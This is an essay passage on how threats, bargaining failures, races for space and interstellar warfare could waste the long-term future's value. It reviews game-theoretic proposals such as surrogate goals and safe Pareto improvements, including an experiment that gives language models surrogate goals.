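Suppose a civilisation has a million units of resources and uses 1% of them to carry out threats. If a unit can produce as much bad as good, and the rest goes to the best possible use, there are 990,000 units of good and 10,000 of bad. On a view that weighs good and bad equally and sets no limit on value, the total is 980,000, or 2% below the maximum. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the harm counts for 1,000,000, which exceeds the good, so the future is worse than nothing. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected edition of Forethought's essays, gives both results for a 1% share.

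Other views put a ceiling on how good the future can be, and the result depends on whether the ceiling applies before or after goods and bads are added together. Suppose the ceiling is 100 units, and the future contains 990,000 units of good and 10,000 of bad. If a view combines them *jointly*, the total is 980,000 before the ceiling applies, so the future still counts as perfect. If a view limits them *separately*, the goods are worth only 100. The total is then zero if the bads have a floor of −100. If they have no floor, the total is −9,900, and the future counts as terrible even though it contains 99 times as much good as bad.

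Moorhouse and MacAskill ask, for each possible view, whether trade would lead to a mostly great future (one above 50%). They assume that threats that are carried out use up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Ceiling on value | How goods and bads count | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Jointly, with bads not much heavier | Mostly great |
| Yes | Jointly, with bads much heavier | Not mostly great |
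| Yes | Separately, with a floor at least as far from zero as the ceiling | Zero at best |
| Yes | Separately, with no floor or a much deeper one | Worse than nothing |
| No | Bads not much heavier | Uncertain |
| No | Bads much heavier | Not mostly great |

If society could prevent value-destroying threats, they think the future would still fall short of mostly great only on the linear views. On those views, most of the shortfall arises because people with different values want the same galaxies for different ends. When bads weigh no more than goods, executed threats in the 1% example lower the future's value by only two points, so removing them would be a weak reason to accept a ruler whose values might be wrong. The case for accepting one is much stronger on views that give extra weight to bads or count them separately.

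Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that society should try hard to prevent executed threats, even at some sacrifice, because most of the views they consider are sensitive to such threats and nobody can be sure which view is right. This is a reason to look for an effective method that sacrifices as little as possible. A single controller might prevent these threats, but it would sacrifice a lot if it removed most of the values that trade would have served. A legal system might also work, though they doubt that one able to prevent these threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

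### Why a rational party would carry out a threat

All of this assumes that some threats fail and that the threatener then carries them out, which by definition they would rather not do. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* observes that a successful threat does not have to be carried out, whereas a successful promise has to be kept. Schelling went further and argued that the more certain it is that someone will carry out a threat, the less likely they are to have to. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 2022) describes how nuclear strategists of the 1950s combined these ideas to argue that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but a serious threat of one could be entirely rational.

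A threatener who can still back down often will, so the dangerous threats come from parties that have given up this freedom. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who must yield if he sees what has happened. *Credible Commitments* makes a similar point about American troops in Cold War Europe. A Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, which would have forced the United States to fight even if it cared little for Europe.

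Such devices work only if the other side notices in time and can still give way. If the target has already committed itself to refusing, Schelling writes, the threatener can only guarantee the disaster it threatens. A commitment race can have the same result. Evidence of a commitment often arrives through newspapers and hearsay, and a commitment may harden gradually through a series of actions, so neither side may know exactly when the other could no longer retreat.

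Threats may also be carried out because the threatener is uncertain about the target. Suppose Alice would gain three galaxies if a threat worked and lose one if she had to carry it out. She has to commit to carrying it out before she knows whether a particular target will give in. If four in five do, she gains 2.2 galaxies per threat on average (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1), and she carries out one threat in five. She makes an average gain as long as more than a quarter of her targets give in.

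The result is much worse if Alice can do harm with few resources. If she needed only a hundredth of a galaxy to carry out a threat, she would gain on average from making threats even if just one target in 300 gave in, in which case she would carry out nearly all of them. This could happen if Bob thinks that a small amount of suffering outweighs a very large amount of happiness. The views on which executed threats do the most damage are therefore also the views whose holders others can threaten with the fewest resources.

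Reputation can make it worthwhile to carry out a threat after a refusal. Schelling notes that a party may do so for the sake of later threats, even when it has nothing more to gain from this one. Suppose Alice is one of ten powers, and she threatens another, which refuses. She loses one galaxy by carrying out the threat, but she gains two if this leads each of the other eight to give her a quarter of a galaxy more in future. Her target may also want to protect its own reputation. Both sides then have a good reason to hold firm, and both know it, but they may still end up with the outcome neither wanted.

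Finally, a threat may be carried out by mistake. An automatic system may malfunction, or it may punish a target that has complied. Schelling held that no threat is too large if it works, except that people may find an enormous one hard to believe. Once errors are possible, a larger threat also does more damage when something goes wrong, so a careful threatener has a reason to make the smallest threat that will succeed. But this restrains Alice only to the extent that she bears the damage herself. If she is indifferent to animals and an accident harms a trillion of them, she loses only the resources it uses.

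The natural reply is that these situations should rarely arise in equilibrium, when each party is responding as well as it can to the others. If Bob can see that Alice has committed to carrying out her threat, and it is too late for him to commit to refusing, he gives in. If Alice can see that Bob will never give in, she gains nothing by threatening him. Either way, nobody carries out a threat. In Nash's theory the parties always reach agreement, so the expected harm is zero. Very capable AIs might come close to these conditions if they could inspect one another's commitments.

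This reply is right about a world without uncertainty, but it leaves two problems. First, executed threats might be rare either because nobody makes threats or because everyone gives in to them, and in the second case people with good values may still lose most of what they had. Second, even a few executed threats may do too much damage. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, spending half a percent of resources on executed threats destroys about half of the future's value. The reply therefore needs a reason to think that the share would be far below one percent, and a general expectation that clever parties avoid waste is not enough.

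Forethought's work contains no such estimate. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that very little has been written publicly about threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely and researchers are reluctant to spread their findings. They admit they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance", and their 1% is only an illustration. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse told a reader that the essays leave out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, and that neither he nor MacAskill thinks such futures very unlikely.

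## Bargaining policies that leave threats unrewarded

Alice gains nothing by threatening Bob if she can see that he will never give in. Some people therefore expect competent parties to adopt policies that leave threats unrewarded. Threats would then be rare, and the first premise would be false.

### Refusing always or sometimes

The simplest such policy is to refuse every threat but still take warnings seriously. A bank's letters about repossession are warnings, for example, and a borrower who treated them as extortion would lose their home.

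Simply refusing unfair offers works badly when two parties have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose Alice and Bob must divide 10 units. Alice proposes a split, and if Bob rejects it, neither gets anything. Bob thinks 5 each is fair and rejects anything less, which gives Alice a good reason to offer him 5. But if she sincerely believes she deserves 6 and offers him 4, he rejects it and they lose all 10.

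Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested refusing unfair offers only some of the time. Bob accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that Alice would have done better by making a fair one. If she tries to keep 6, he accepts with a probability just under 5/6, and if she tries to keep 9, just under 5/9. Either way she can expect slightly less than 5, so she does best by offering him 5. If she insists on keeping 6, he still gets 4 most of the time. He responds the same way whether she is greedy or has a different idea of fairness, so he doesn't have to find out which.

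The policy still wastes an average of a sixth of the 10 units when Alice insists on 6, and four ninths when she insists on 9.

A small chance of refusal is enough to make a threat unprofitable when a failed threat would be terrible for the threatener too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose a crash is worth −100 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each. If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver can expect only 1.85 (0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100), less than the 2 from the coin toss.

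When harm takes few resources to inflict, Bob has to refuse nearly every threat. In the earlier example, where Alice needed only a hundredth of a galaxy to carry out a threat, her threats stay unprofitable only if he gives in less than once in 300 times. Graded refusal then barely differs from plain refusal, and Bob suffers the full harm if Alice has misjudged him.

Alice can also commit herself to a threat as firmly as Bob can commit himself to refusing it. Bob wants a policy that doesn't depend on what Alice does, so that she gains nothing by threatening him, while Alice wants to threaten him whatever his policy is, so that he may as well pay. She could send a subordinate who has no authority to change the terms, or leave the matter to a machine. Defenders of refusal answer that Bob should treat the subordinate or the machine as if it were Alice, since she is the one who would profit. That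 is sensible advice, but if both commit themselves, Alice carries out the threat. The target would need some other advantage, such as an agreement among many targets to refuse together.

### The CoCo value and the power to harm

A policy of refusing unfair demands needs a standard of fairness, and some well-known standards reward the power to harm. In the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor examines one of these, the *CoCo value* (short for cooperative-competitive), which applies when two parties can pay each other. They split equally the most they could produce together. Then they imagine a contest in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and whoever would lose pays the winner half the margin.

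In the earlier case, Alice and Bob can produce 100 together or 30 each alone, and Alice can spend 5 to destroy 25 of what Bob has. The cooperative part of the CoCo value gives each of them 50. In the contest, she would use her weapon and finish with 25 to his 5, so he gives her half the difference, 10. They end up with 60 and 40, the same as in Nash's theory. Alice never has to fire the weapon, but everyone now has a reason to invent worse weapons. In Diffractor's example, someone acquires an option that they don't care about but that their opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The CoCo value entitles them to $500 for not using it.

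The CoCo value is the only formula that satisfies a certain list of attractive axioms, so a formula that doesn't reward weapons has to break one of them. Diffractor drops the axiom that having more options never leaves a party worse off. In Chicken, for example, an extra option can hurt a driver. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves, but if someone installs a wheel, the opponent can ask the driver to take turns swerving. The axiom also leads to rewarding weapons. Bob might well pay off a neighbour who can't help harming him, and the axiom then requires that a neighbour who can choose between harming him and leaving him alone receive at least as much. Without the axiom, Bob can pay the first neighbour and refuse the second.

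Diffractor's first alternative changes what happens if the talks fail. Under the CoCo value, Alice's plan for that case is to fire the weapon, even though she wouldn't want to fire it if the talks did fail. The alternative allows only plans in which each party does the best it can for itself given what the other does. Alice would leave the weapon alone, and the two would divide the 100 equally. But most games have many such pairs of plans, some better for Alice and others better for Bob, so the parties face another bargaining problem in choosing among them.

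### The ROSE value

The sequence then proposes the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction), which avoids the choice by taking an average. A coin toss decides who acts first, and the other party is assumed to respond by doing what is best for itself. The first party can pay the other just enough to get it to do what is best for the two of them combined, so the first party chooses the action that leaves it the most after this payment. That amount becomes its claim. The second party then offers to meet the claim in full if they both follow the best joint plan, and keeps everything else. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets from going first and going second.

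Suppose Alice and Bob share equally whatever they produce together. If Alice goes first and doesn't fire her weapon, the total is 100 and Bob can get 50, so she can claim 50. If she goes first and fires it, the total falls to 70 and Bob can get only 25, so she can claim only 45. Firing reduces what she must leave to Bob, but it reduces the total by more. Even if firing took nothing from her, the total would fall by exactly as much as Bob's share, and she would gain nothing. Both therefore end up with 50, however destructive the weapon is.

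With more than two parties, the average covers every order in which they could act. A simpler extension treated each coalition as one large player, but it gave some members less than they could get alone, so they would have had no reason to take part.

This resistance applies only to weapons that do the same damage whatever the target does. Suppose Bob can carry out a plan worth 60 to him and 20 to Alice, or another worth 20 to him and 50 to her. At first Alice can do nothing except pay him, and the ROSE value gives Bob 60 and Alice 20. Then she builds a device that ruins the plan he prefers and leaves the other one alone. If she goes first, she can use it to push him into the plan that gives her 50. He then offers her a total of 50 to put the device away, carries out his preferred plan, and keeps 30. If Bob goes first, the device doesn't help her and she gets 20 as before. On average she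 now gets 35 and he gets 45, so a conditional threat has gained her 15.

The sequence acknowledges this but notes that the gain from such threats is not proportional to the harm. Alice would still earn 15 if her device did a thousand times as much damage to Bob. If both sides had perfected conditional threats, the result would resemble a coin toss over who gets their way. The author later described another formula for two parties that provably avoids the problem, but had not finished checking it or found a version for more parties.

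A reader objected that the ROSE value is unfair to a baker. If Bob has already baked a loaf that he can only give to Alice or throw away, she owes him a cent for it. The same reader suggested that Bob phone Alice before he starts baking. If the ingredients cost him a dollar, she would have to commit to paying $1.01. If there is an even chance that she will want the bread, she could instead commit to paying $2.02 only if she does. This covers his costs but leaves almost all the gain to her. The objection matters for moral trade because a formula that gives people nothing for withholding harm may also give them very little for help they can provide at no loss to themselves.

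Another difficulty is that when the parties cannot pay one another, a bargain may have several ROSE solutions, and Alice and Bob may prefer different ones. The author proposes that they bargain over which to choose, with a better fallback after each round, until very little is left in dispute. Nobody has proved that this works. One reader pointed out that an obstinate party could threaten to wreck everything over the little that remains. The author replied that such a party may always turn up, but others can at least make sure it gains nothing by being obstinate.

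### Making failed threats harmless

Refusal policies and fair-division formulas are meant to deter threats. Another approach accepts that some threats will fail and tries to ensure that carrying them out does little harm. An agent adopts a *surrogate goal*, something it did not previously care about, so that others will threaten that instead of what really matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the approach in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first wrote about it publicly in 2017.

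Suppose Bob cares about animals and has an AI bargain for him. He designs it to give as much weight to preventing Alice from filling a galaxy with platinum spheres as to preventing her from filling one with mistreated animals, though he doesn't care about the spheres himself. Carrying out either threat would use up one of Alice's galaxies, and the AI is equally likely to give in to either, so she does just as well by threatening to make spheres. Bob can give her a reason to choose spheres by making the AI slightly less likely to give in when she threatens to mistreat animals. She gets as much out of him as before, but if the AI refuses and she carries out her threat, she fills a galaxy with useless metal instead of mistreated animals.

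This could make a large difference on moral views that weigh bads heavily. In the earlier example, executed threats that used 1% of resources made the future worse than nothing when bads weighed 100 times as much as goods. If all those threats had targeted surrogate goals, the loss would have been 1% of attainable value. If nine in ten had, the loss would have been 11%.

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized the idea in 2022 for games that people delegate to representatives, whom they can instruct to pursue different goals. Others must be able to check a representative's actual goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) develops a version that needs only promises whose breach others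 can detect afterwards. Courts or reputation could enforce such promises.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the parties and give an example based on Chicken. In their version, the parties first play a *token game*, in which each privately writes down a move and they reveal the moves together. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the parties have promised in advance what they will do after each result. In the example, two parties, A and B, can each hold firm or give way. B can also concede everything, which is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. Giving way is always better for B, so B would never concede everything by choice, but the concession is useful if A compensates B for it.

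| Moves | Payoffs to A and B in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What they have promised to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Fight with probability 5/12, otherwise both give way |
| A holds firm, B gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes everything and A pays B 3 |
| A gives way, B holds firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes everything and A pays B 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes everything and A pays B 4 |

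Every payoff in the token game is half of the original payoff plus 2.5. This halves the differences between payoffs but leaves better moves better, so each party has reason to play as it would have before. Whatever they do, neither ends up worse off than in the original game, and two stubborn parties lose 2 each instead of 9. If each expected the other to back down, each would refuse any deal worth less than 5, and no deal could satisfy them both because the most they can share is 8. They could still agree to play the token game, because they don't need to agree on who would have won.

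The argument assumes that people never choose a move that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are plausible for careful parties. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who uses the same reasoning to decide which of two games Alice and Bob will play. The outsider may be able to tell that one game is better without predicting how Alice and Bob would play either.

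In some games, payments alone cannot improve the outcome. If B's option to concede everything is removed from the example, every peaceful outcome is worth 6 in total, so there is nothing extra to hand out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside investor. The parties promise that if both hold firm, they will settle peacefully but pay the investor the 24 they save by not fighting. This leaves them as badly off as a fight would, so they have the same reasons as before to give way. If each holds firm one time in six, the promise is worth two thirds of a unit (24 × 1/36) to the investor, who pays them that amount in advance. Nobody fights, and together the parties get the full 6 on average.

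The investor must have no influence over how the players play, which would be a problem if ten powers controlled everything. The paper suggests that separate groups of players with unrelated disputes could swap such promises. A conflict between two of the ten powers could then benefit two others.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player, to see how often safe Pareto improvements are available. Token games with payments offered improvements far more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they can divide the gains in many ways.

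### Why someone might decline an improvement

A change that benefits everyone can still fail to win everyone's consent. One reason is that there may be several such changes, and Alice and Bob may each hold out for the one they like best. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem with parties that act through computer programs that can read one another's code. For example, two AI assistants may be arranging a meeting between the parties they represent. One time slot is worth 3 to the first party and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own party's favourite, the parties don't meet and both get nothing.

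A program that can renegotiate first checks what would happen if both sides stuck to their original demands. If the result would be wasteful and the other program can also renegotiate, each lists the better outcomes it would accept, and they choose one that is on both lists. In this example, they can agree on the slot worth 1 to each. If the lists don't overlap, both programs return to their original demands. Each party therefore does at least as well by using such a program, provided it is sure that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

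DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under a similar assumption, each party can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. This is roughly what it would get by giving the other side everything it wanted. Here each party would get 1, for a total of 2 out of the 4 they could have shared. A party's willingness to accept this minimum doesn't encourage the other side to be stubborn, because the other side gains no more from a clash than from surrendering.

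The guarantee helps most when a clash would be worse than surrender, as when someone carries out a terrible threat. It helps much less in an ordinary war over resources. In the earlier example, two AIs each demanded 60% of a prize worth 100, and the war left them with 30 each. Giving up the whole prize would have left either of them with nothing, so both were already above the guaranteed minimum. A lottery with the same odds as the war would waste nothing and be worth 50 to each. DiGiovanni and colleagues give such a lottery as an example of a safe Pareto improvement, but their theorem does not guarantee that the two AIs would agree to it.

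Another reason to decline is that an improvement may change how the parties behave beforehand. Once a failed threat can no longer hurt Bob, he may want his AI to refuse more often. Alice would then get less than before and would do better to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the animals. The improvement was shown to benefit both of them only on the assumption that Bob would bargain as before. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements. An improvement may beat the parties' default strategies, but they may prefer some other strategy to both.

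Oesterheld proposes that Bob adopt the surrogate goal before he makes his other commitments. An AI that really dislikes platinum spheres has something to lose when it refuses, so it has no reason to become reckless. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead look for changes that make everyone better off whatever programs they start with. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled what Alice should require before she takes part. She might require only that Bob demand no more from her than he would from someone who refused to take part. Or she might also require that he demand no more than if he had never expected to use the device, which means he must have ignored it in every earlier decision that affected his bargaining position.

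The surrogate goal must also be exactly as tempting a target as the real one, and Bob may not know what tempts Alice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes such private information as a central obstacle. His later model, *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019), considers a threatener who knows better than the target how third parties would react. If other powers would punish Alice for mistreating animals but not for making platinum spheres, threatening to make spheres is less risky for her, so she may make threats more often. If Bob overcorrects for this, she will go back to threatening animals.

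### Can AI models use these devices?

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) gave language models the surrogate goal of preventing others from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A model passes if it is as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as it was to the ordinary one.

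Simply explaining the idea to the model worked poorly. Two other methods made its responses to surrogate and ordinary threats nearly match. One was further training on examples. The other used three separate steps, in which the model checked for a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat it stood for, and responded to the new version with no indication that it had been rewritten. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% after further training.

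In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the instructions before they could test anything. Their models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and no opponent chose which target to threaten. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can produce the required behaviour in a model, but it leaves open whether a clever extorter would threaten the decoy target instead of the real one.

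The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, since everyone gains from them. Its 2026 agenda is mostly about how AIs could lose that option. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a natural precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to limit the damage in a later conflict. The developers could have prevented this by making an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available.

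The agenda also reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when researchers supply a lot of background, though the models help with some tasks. This is an informal impression, and the organisation plans to build tests of whether models endorse commitments that would rule such improvements out. The weakness may disappear as models improve, so it matters most if people rely on AI advice about commitments before then.

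### What would still be lost

Someone who enjoys cruelty will not be satisfied with platinum spheres and will not stop because Bob refuses to give in. Such a person is not making a threat as defined here, but many real extorters may be partly sadistic. An extorter who slightly prefers the real harm will threaten it unless Bob's AI is noticeably less likely to give in to that threat. Mistakes are also hard to prevent. A threatener that misunderstands Bob's policy may threaten him anyway, and one that has never heard of his surrogate goal will threaten what he really cares about.

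Disagreements about fairness would still waste something, though less than they do now. If in one dispute in ten one party insisted on 60% while the other thought half was fair, and they lost the whole prize whenever talks failed, graded refusal would waste about 1.7% of everything in dispute, compared with 10% for plain refusal. Successful extortion is a separate problem, because surrogate goals deliberately leave the payments unchanged.

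These devices could therefore reduce conflict loss to a few percent among parties that can inspect one another's commitments and that adopt the devices before making any other commitments. The reduction would be largest on views that weigh bads heavily, which are also the views on which threats most strongly supported the first premise. In a commitment race, however, the parties may lock in their demands before they have heard of surrogate goals. Two AIs that have each unconditionally demanded 60% may later learn how they could have avoided a war, but be unable to change their demands.

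## Races and wars over space

Powers that bargain well still have to divide the universe between them, and on linear values nearly everything worth having lies in other galaxies. Rivals could waste that value by burning resources in a race to claim those galaxies, or by fighting over them after they are settled. The race can waste a great deal even if settled galaxies are safe from attack and no war ever happens.

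### Burning resources for speed

Bostrom's worry about a race for space rests on Robin Hanson's model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow there for a while, then launch seeds towards other oases. Whoever lands first owns the oasis. The colonists' values vary, each colony decides for itself, and the process has been going on for a very long time.

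Suppose a colony at the front launches a million seeds, and ten survive to found new colonies. Its line of descendants is growing, so it can give up some of that growth for speed, either by launching sooner with fewer seeds or by flying further between stops and losing more of them on the way. Any branch that does this pulls ahead and takes the next oases. The front stops speeding up only when each colony's seeds leave one survivor on average, because a faster branch would die out. By then the leading colonies are turning everything they grow into seeds, and nearly all of the seeds perish.

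Hanson concludes that colonists would leave large amounts of resources behind rather than burn everything. Most would hurry on, and any who fell behind would be eager to catch up, so they would skip resources that grow too slowly to be worth their time. An abandoned star is as much of a loss as a burnt one if nobody comes back for it, but more patient settlers could still use it. On a mailing list that year, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions and leave the interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for long but said someone would need to work out a model to see.

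Selection in Hanson's model needs many generations of colonies. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong later outlined how a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. This would involve few generations, which would give the greediest colonists much less time to take over. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg then asked how much a civilisation would spend to arrive as early as possible.

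If a civilisation makes a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, their highest speed, as a share of the speed of light, is √(1 − *f*²). With half the mass in probes, they travel at 87% of light speed and take 1.155 billion years to cover a billion light-years. With a tenth, they travel at 99.5% and arrive 150 million years sooner, but there are only a fifth as many. Cutting the fraction to a hundredth reduces the number of probes by another factor of ten and saves only five million more years. Dust and radiation would probably keep racers below these top speeds, so there is a limit to what they gain by burning more mass.

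Settlers would not need to burn much matter to race. A probe that must brake from 99.5% of light speed has to start with about 20 times the mass of its payload, even with a perfect rocket. With a payload of 500 tonnes, the heaviest that Sandberg mentions, launching one probe for each of 20 billion galaxies would use less than a thirty-thousandth of the Moon's mass, and launching a thousand for each would use about 3%. These figures assume perfect conversion of matter into energy, but even a very inefficient launch would use little compared with the matter in billions of galaxies. The race would waste a large share of attainable value only if settlers kept burning the resources they found when they arrived.

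The race may still give rivals a reason to fight before it begins. Sandberg shows that if two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can take everything by sending the same probes to the same places slightly faster. If the poorer group concentrates on a few galaxies, the richer one can do the same. The poorer group does better if it launches in secret or gambles on probes that will probably fail. Launching early does not always help, because over a billion light-years a ship that is faster by one billionth of light speed makes up for a year's delay. Well-informed racers may therefore wait until their technology stops improving, and then the richer group wins. The poorer group can foresee this and, like a state whose rival is growing stronger, may prefer a war now to a peace that leaves it with almost nothing.

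An agreement to divide the galaxies before anyone launched would remove both the waste and the reason for war. But Hanson thought it would be hard to enforce property rights against seeds that travel near the speed of light. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Settlers who only want to grow

Parties who want galaxies for some further purpose, even making paperclips, would all prefer a slower and less wasteful race. Settlers with *locust* values would not, because they want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody could offer it anything for holding back. Someone might create locusts deliberately, or Hanson's kind of selection might gradually turn other settlers into something like them.

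Settlers with better values can copy most of what locusts do by expanding at full speed first and putting the galaxies to good use later. They are at a disadvantage only if keeping up requires destroying things they care about, and Sandberg's figures suggest that burning more resources adds very little speed. The larger danger is that locusts might take galaxies that others have already settled.

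In a 2025 online discussion of locusts, a commenter put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and therefore expected that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the value of the future. This estimate assumes that locusts take everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. But even if defenders have the advantage, locusts would keep whatever they reached first. If that were a tenth of all galaxies, the expected loss would be 28% (10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%). Locusts would burn the first 10% even if they had no rivals, so that part of the loss is not due to conflict.

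The commenter's 80% is a guess, but physics offers some help in judging it.

### Fighting over settled galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy is controlled by a single civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has no useful technology left to invent. Nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that such a war would be strongly *defense-dominant*, meaning that holding a galaxy would take far fewer resources than conquering it. Both Millidge and the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis in a 2026 video, consider attacks with lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

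A civilisation that had surrounded its stars with energy collectors (Dyson spheres) could use them to power lasers. Millidge supposes that a galaxy could focus 10³⁵ watts on a region a few hundred kilometres across. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a millisecond. Millidge gives 10 microseconds and Wiblin "a few microseconds", but both are too short. The Earth would have no warning, because no signal could travel faster than the beam.

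Millidge also underestimates how large the laser must be. A beam spreads as it travels, and the width of its spot is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the opening the light comes from. For visible light over 2.5 million light-years, a spot the size of the Earth needs an opening about a million kilometres wide. For a spot a few hundred kilometres across, the opening must be tens of millions of kilometres wide, not the thousands Millidge suggests. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a critique of the essay, points out this mistake but gives an opening about a thousand times wider than its own formula requires. The Earth would still be vulnerable, because an array of mirrors around a star could be wide enough, and even Millidge's smaller lasers would deliver enough energy to destroy the planet in well under an hour.

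The laser's weakness is that it must be aimed using out-of-date information. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough for the attacker to hit them anyway, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then. Millidge therefore advises defenders to make themselves hard to hit by taking the hydrogen out of their stars and spreading it among billions of moving habitats, which could burn it in fusion reactors for billions of years.

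Projectiles can hit moving targets because they carry sensors and can steer as they approach. At 90% of light speed, a projectile needs no explosives, because its energy of motion is greater than the energy contained in its mass. But it arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives defenders time to prepare. At 99% of light speed, the warning shrinks to 25,000 years. Attackers would try to hide the launch and keep the projectiles cold and dark. Defenders would watch for them with sensors far outside the galaxy and could scatter dust in their path, which would damage the projectiles and make them glow. The sensors must be distant because a projectile first spotted one light-hour away, travelling at 90% of light speed, would arrive less than seven minutes later.

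A defender can use a laser to deflect a projectile without destroying it, by blinding its sensors and boiling off some of its surface, which pushes it sideways. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that pushing it far enough takes a lot of energy. In its example, a projectile of a billion kilograms is one light-hour from its target, and the defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second to make it miss by 100 kilometres, which the critique estimates would take 10²⁰ joules. Even if that is right, the attacker would have used about 10²⁶ joules to launch it, a million times as much. Attackers could respond by having each projectile break into many small ones that weave at random, so the defender may have to fire many shots for each hit. Millidge still expects the defender to have the advantage.

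A rocket-powered invasion fleet must carry fuel to slow down when it arrives. By Sandberg's formula, a ship travelling at 87% of light speed needs 3.7 times the mass of its payload with a perfect rocket, but about 64,000 times with a fusion rocket. It could instead brake with a magnetic sail, which needs no fuel because it creates drag against the thin gas between the stars. Either way, slowing down releases energy that the defender can see, possibly for thousands of years. The survivors would then face an entire galaxy's industry without resupply. Millidge expects invaders to be useful only late in a war, as small self-replicating probes that slip through damaged defenses and build weapons from the wreckage.

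### Richer attackers, soft targets and unknown physics

Millidge and Wiblin assume that the two sides are about equally strong. A commenter on Wiblin's post about the video asked what would happen if one civilisation were a billion years ahead and could launch more projectiles than the other could deflect. The stronger civilisation might well win, but winning would not necessarily be worthwhile. Suppose an attack takes 100 times as many resources as the defense against it. A defender that uses 1% of its galaxy's resources on defense then forces the attacker to use as much as the whole galaxy is worth. This is true however many galaxies the attacker owns, so an attacker with linear values that only wants resources should leave the defender alone. Millidge makes the same point about a civilisation that wants only paperclips, which would end up with more of them if it stayed at home.

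Defense dominance also eases the earlier worry that the losses from a war over a galaxy might be too small to leave much room for a deal. An attacker would lose more than it could win, so both sides would prefer a wide range of peaceful settlements to war. But an attacker might still fight because it hates the defender or wants to stop something happening in the defender's galaxy, and with enough resources it could keep up the bombardment for millions of years.

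Guarding against attack also causes losses in peacetime. Dyson spheres and dense clusters of computers are among the most efficient ways to use a galaxy, but they are also the easiest to hit. A dispersed civilisation uses its energy less efficiently, and the great distances between its parts slow down any mind that spans them. It would also have to disperse before any attack, since lasers arrive without warning. Millidge thinks dispersal is worth these losses but doesn't estimate them. If dispersal reduced every power's output to 5% below what its galaxies could produce, conflict loss would be at least 5% even without a war.

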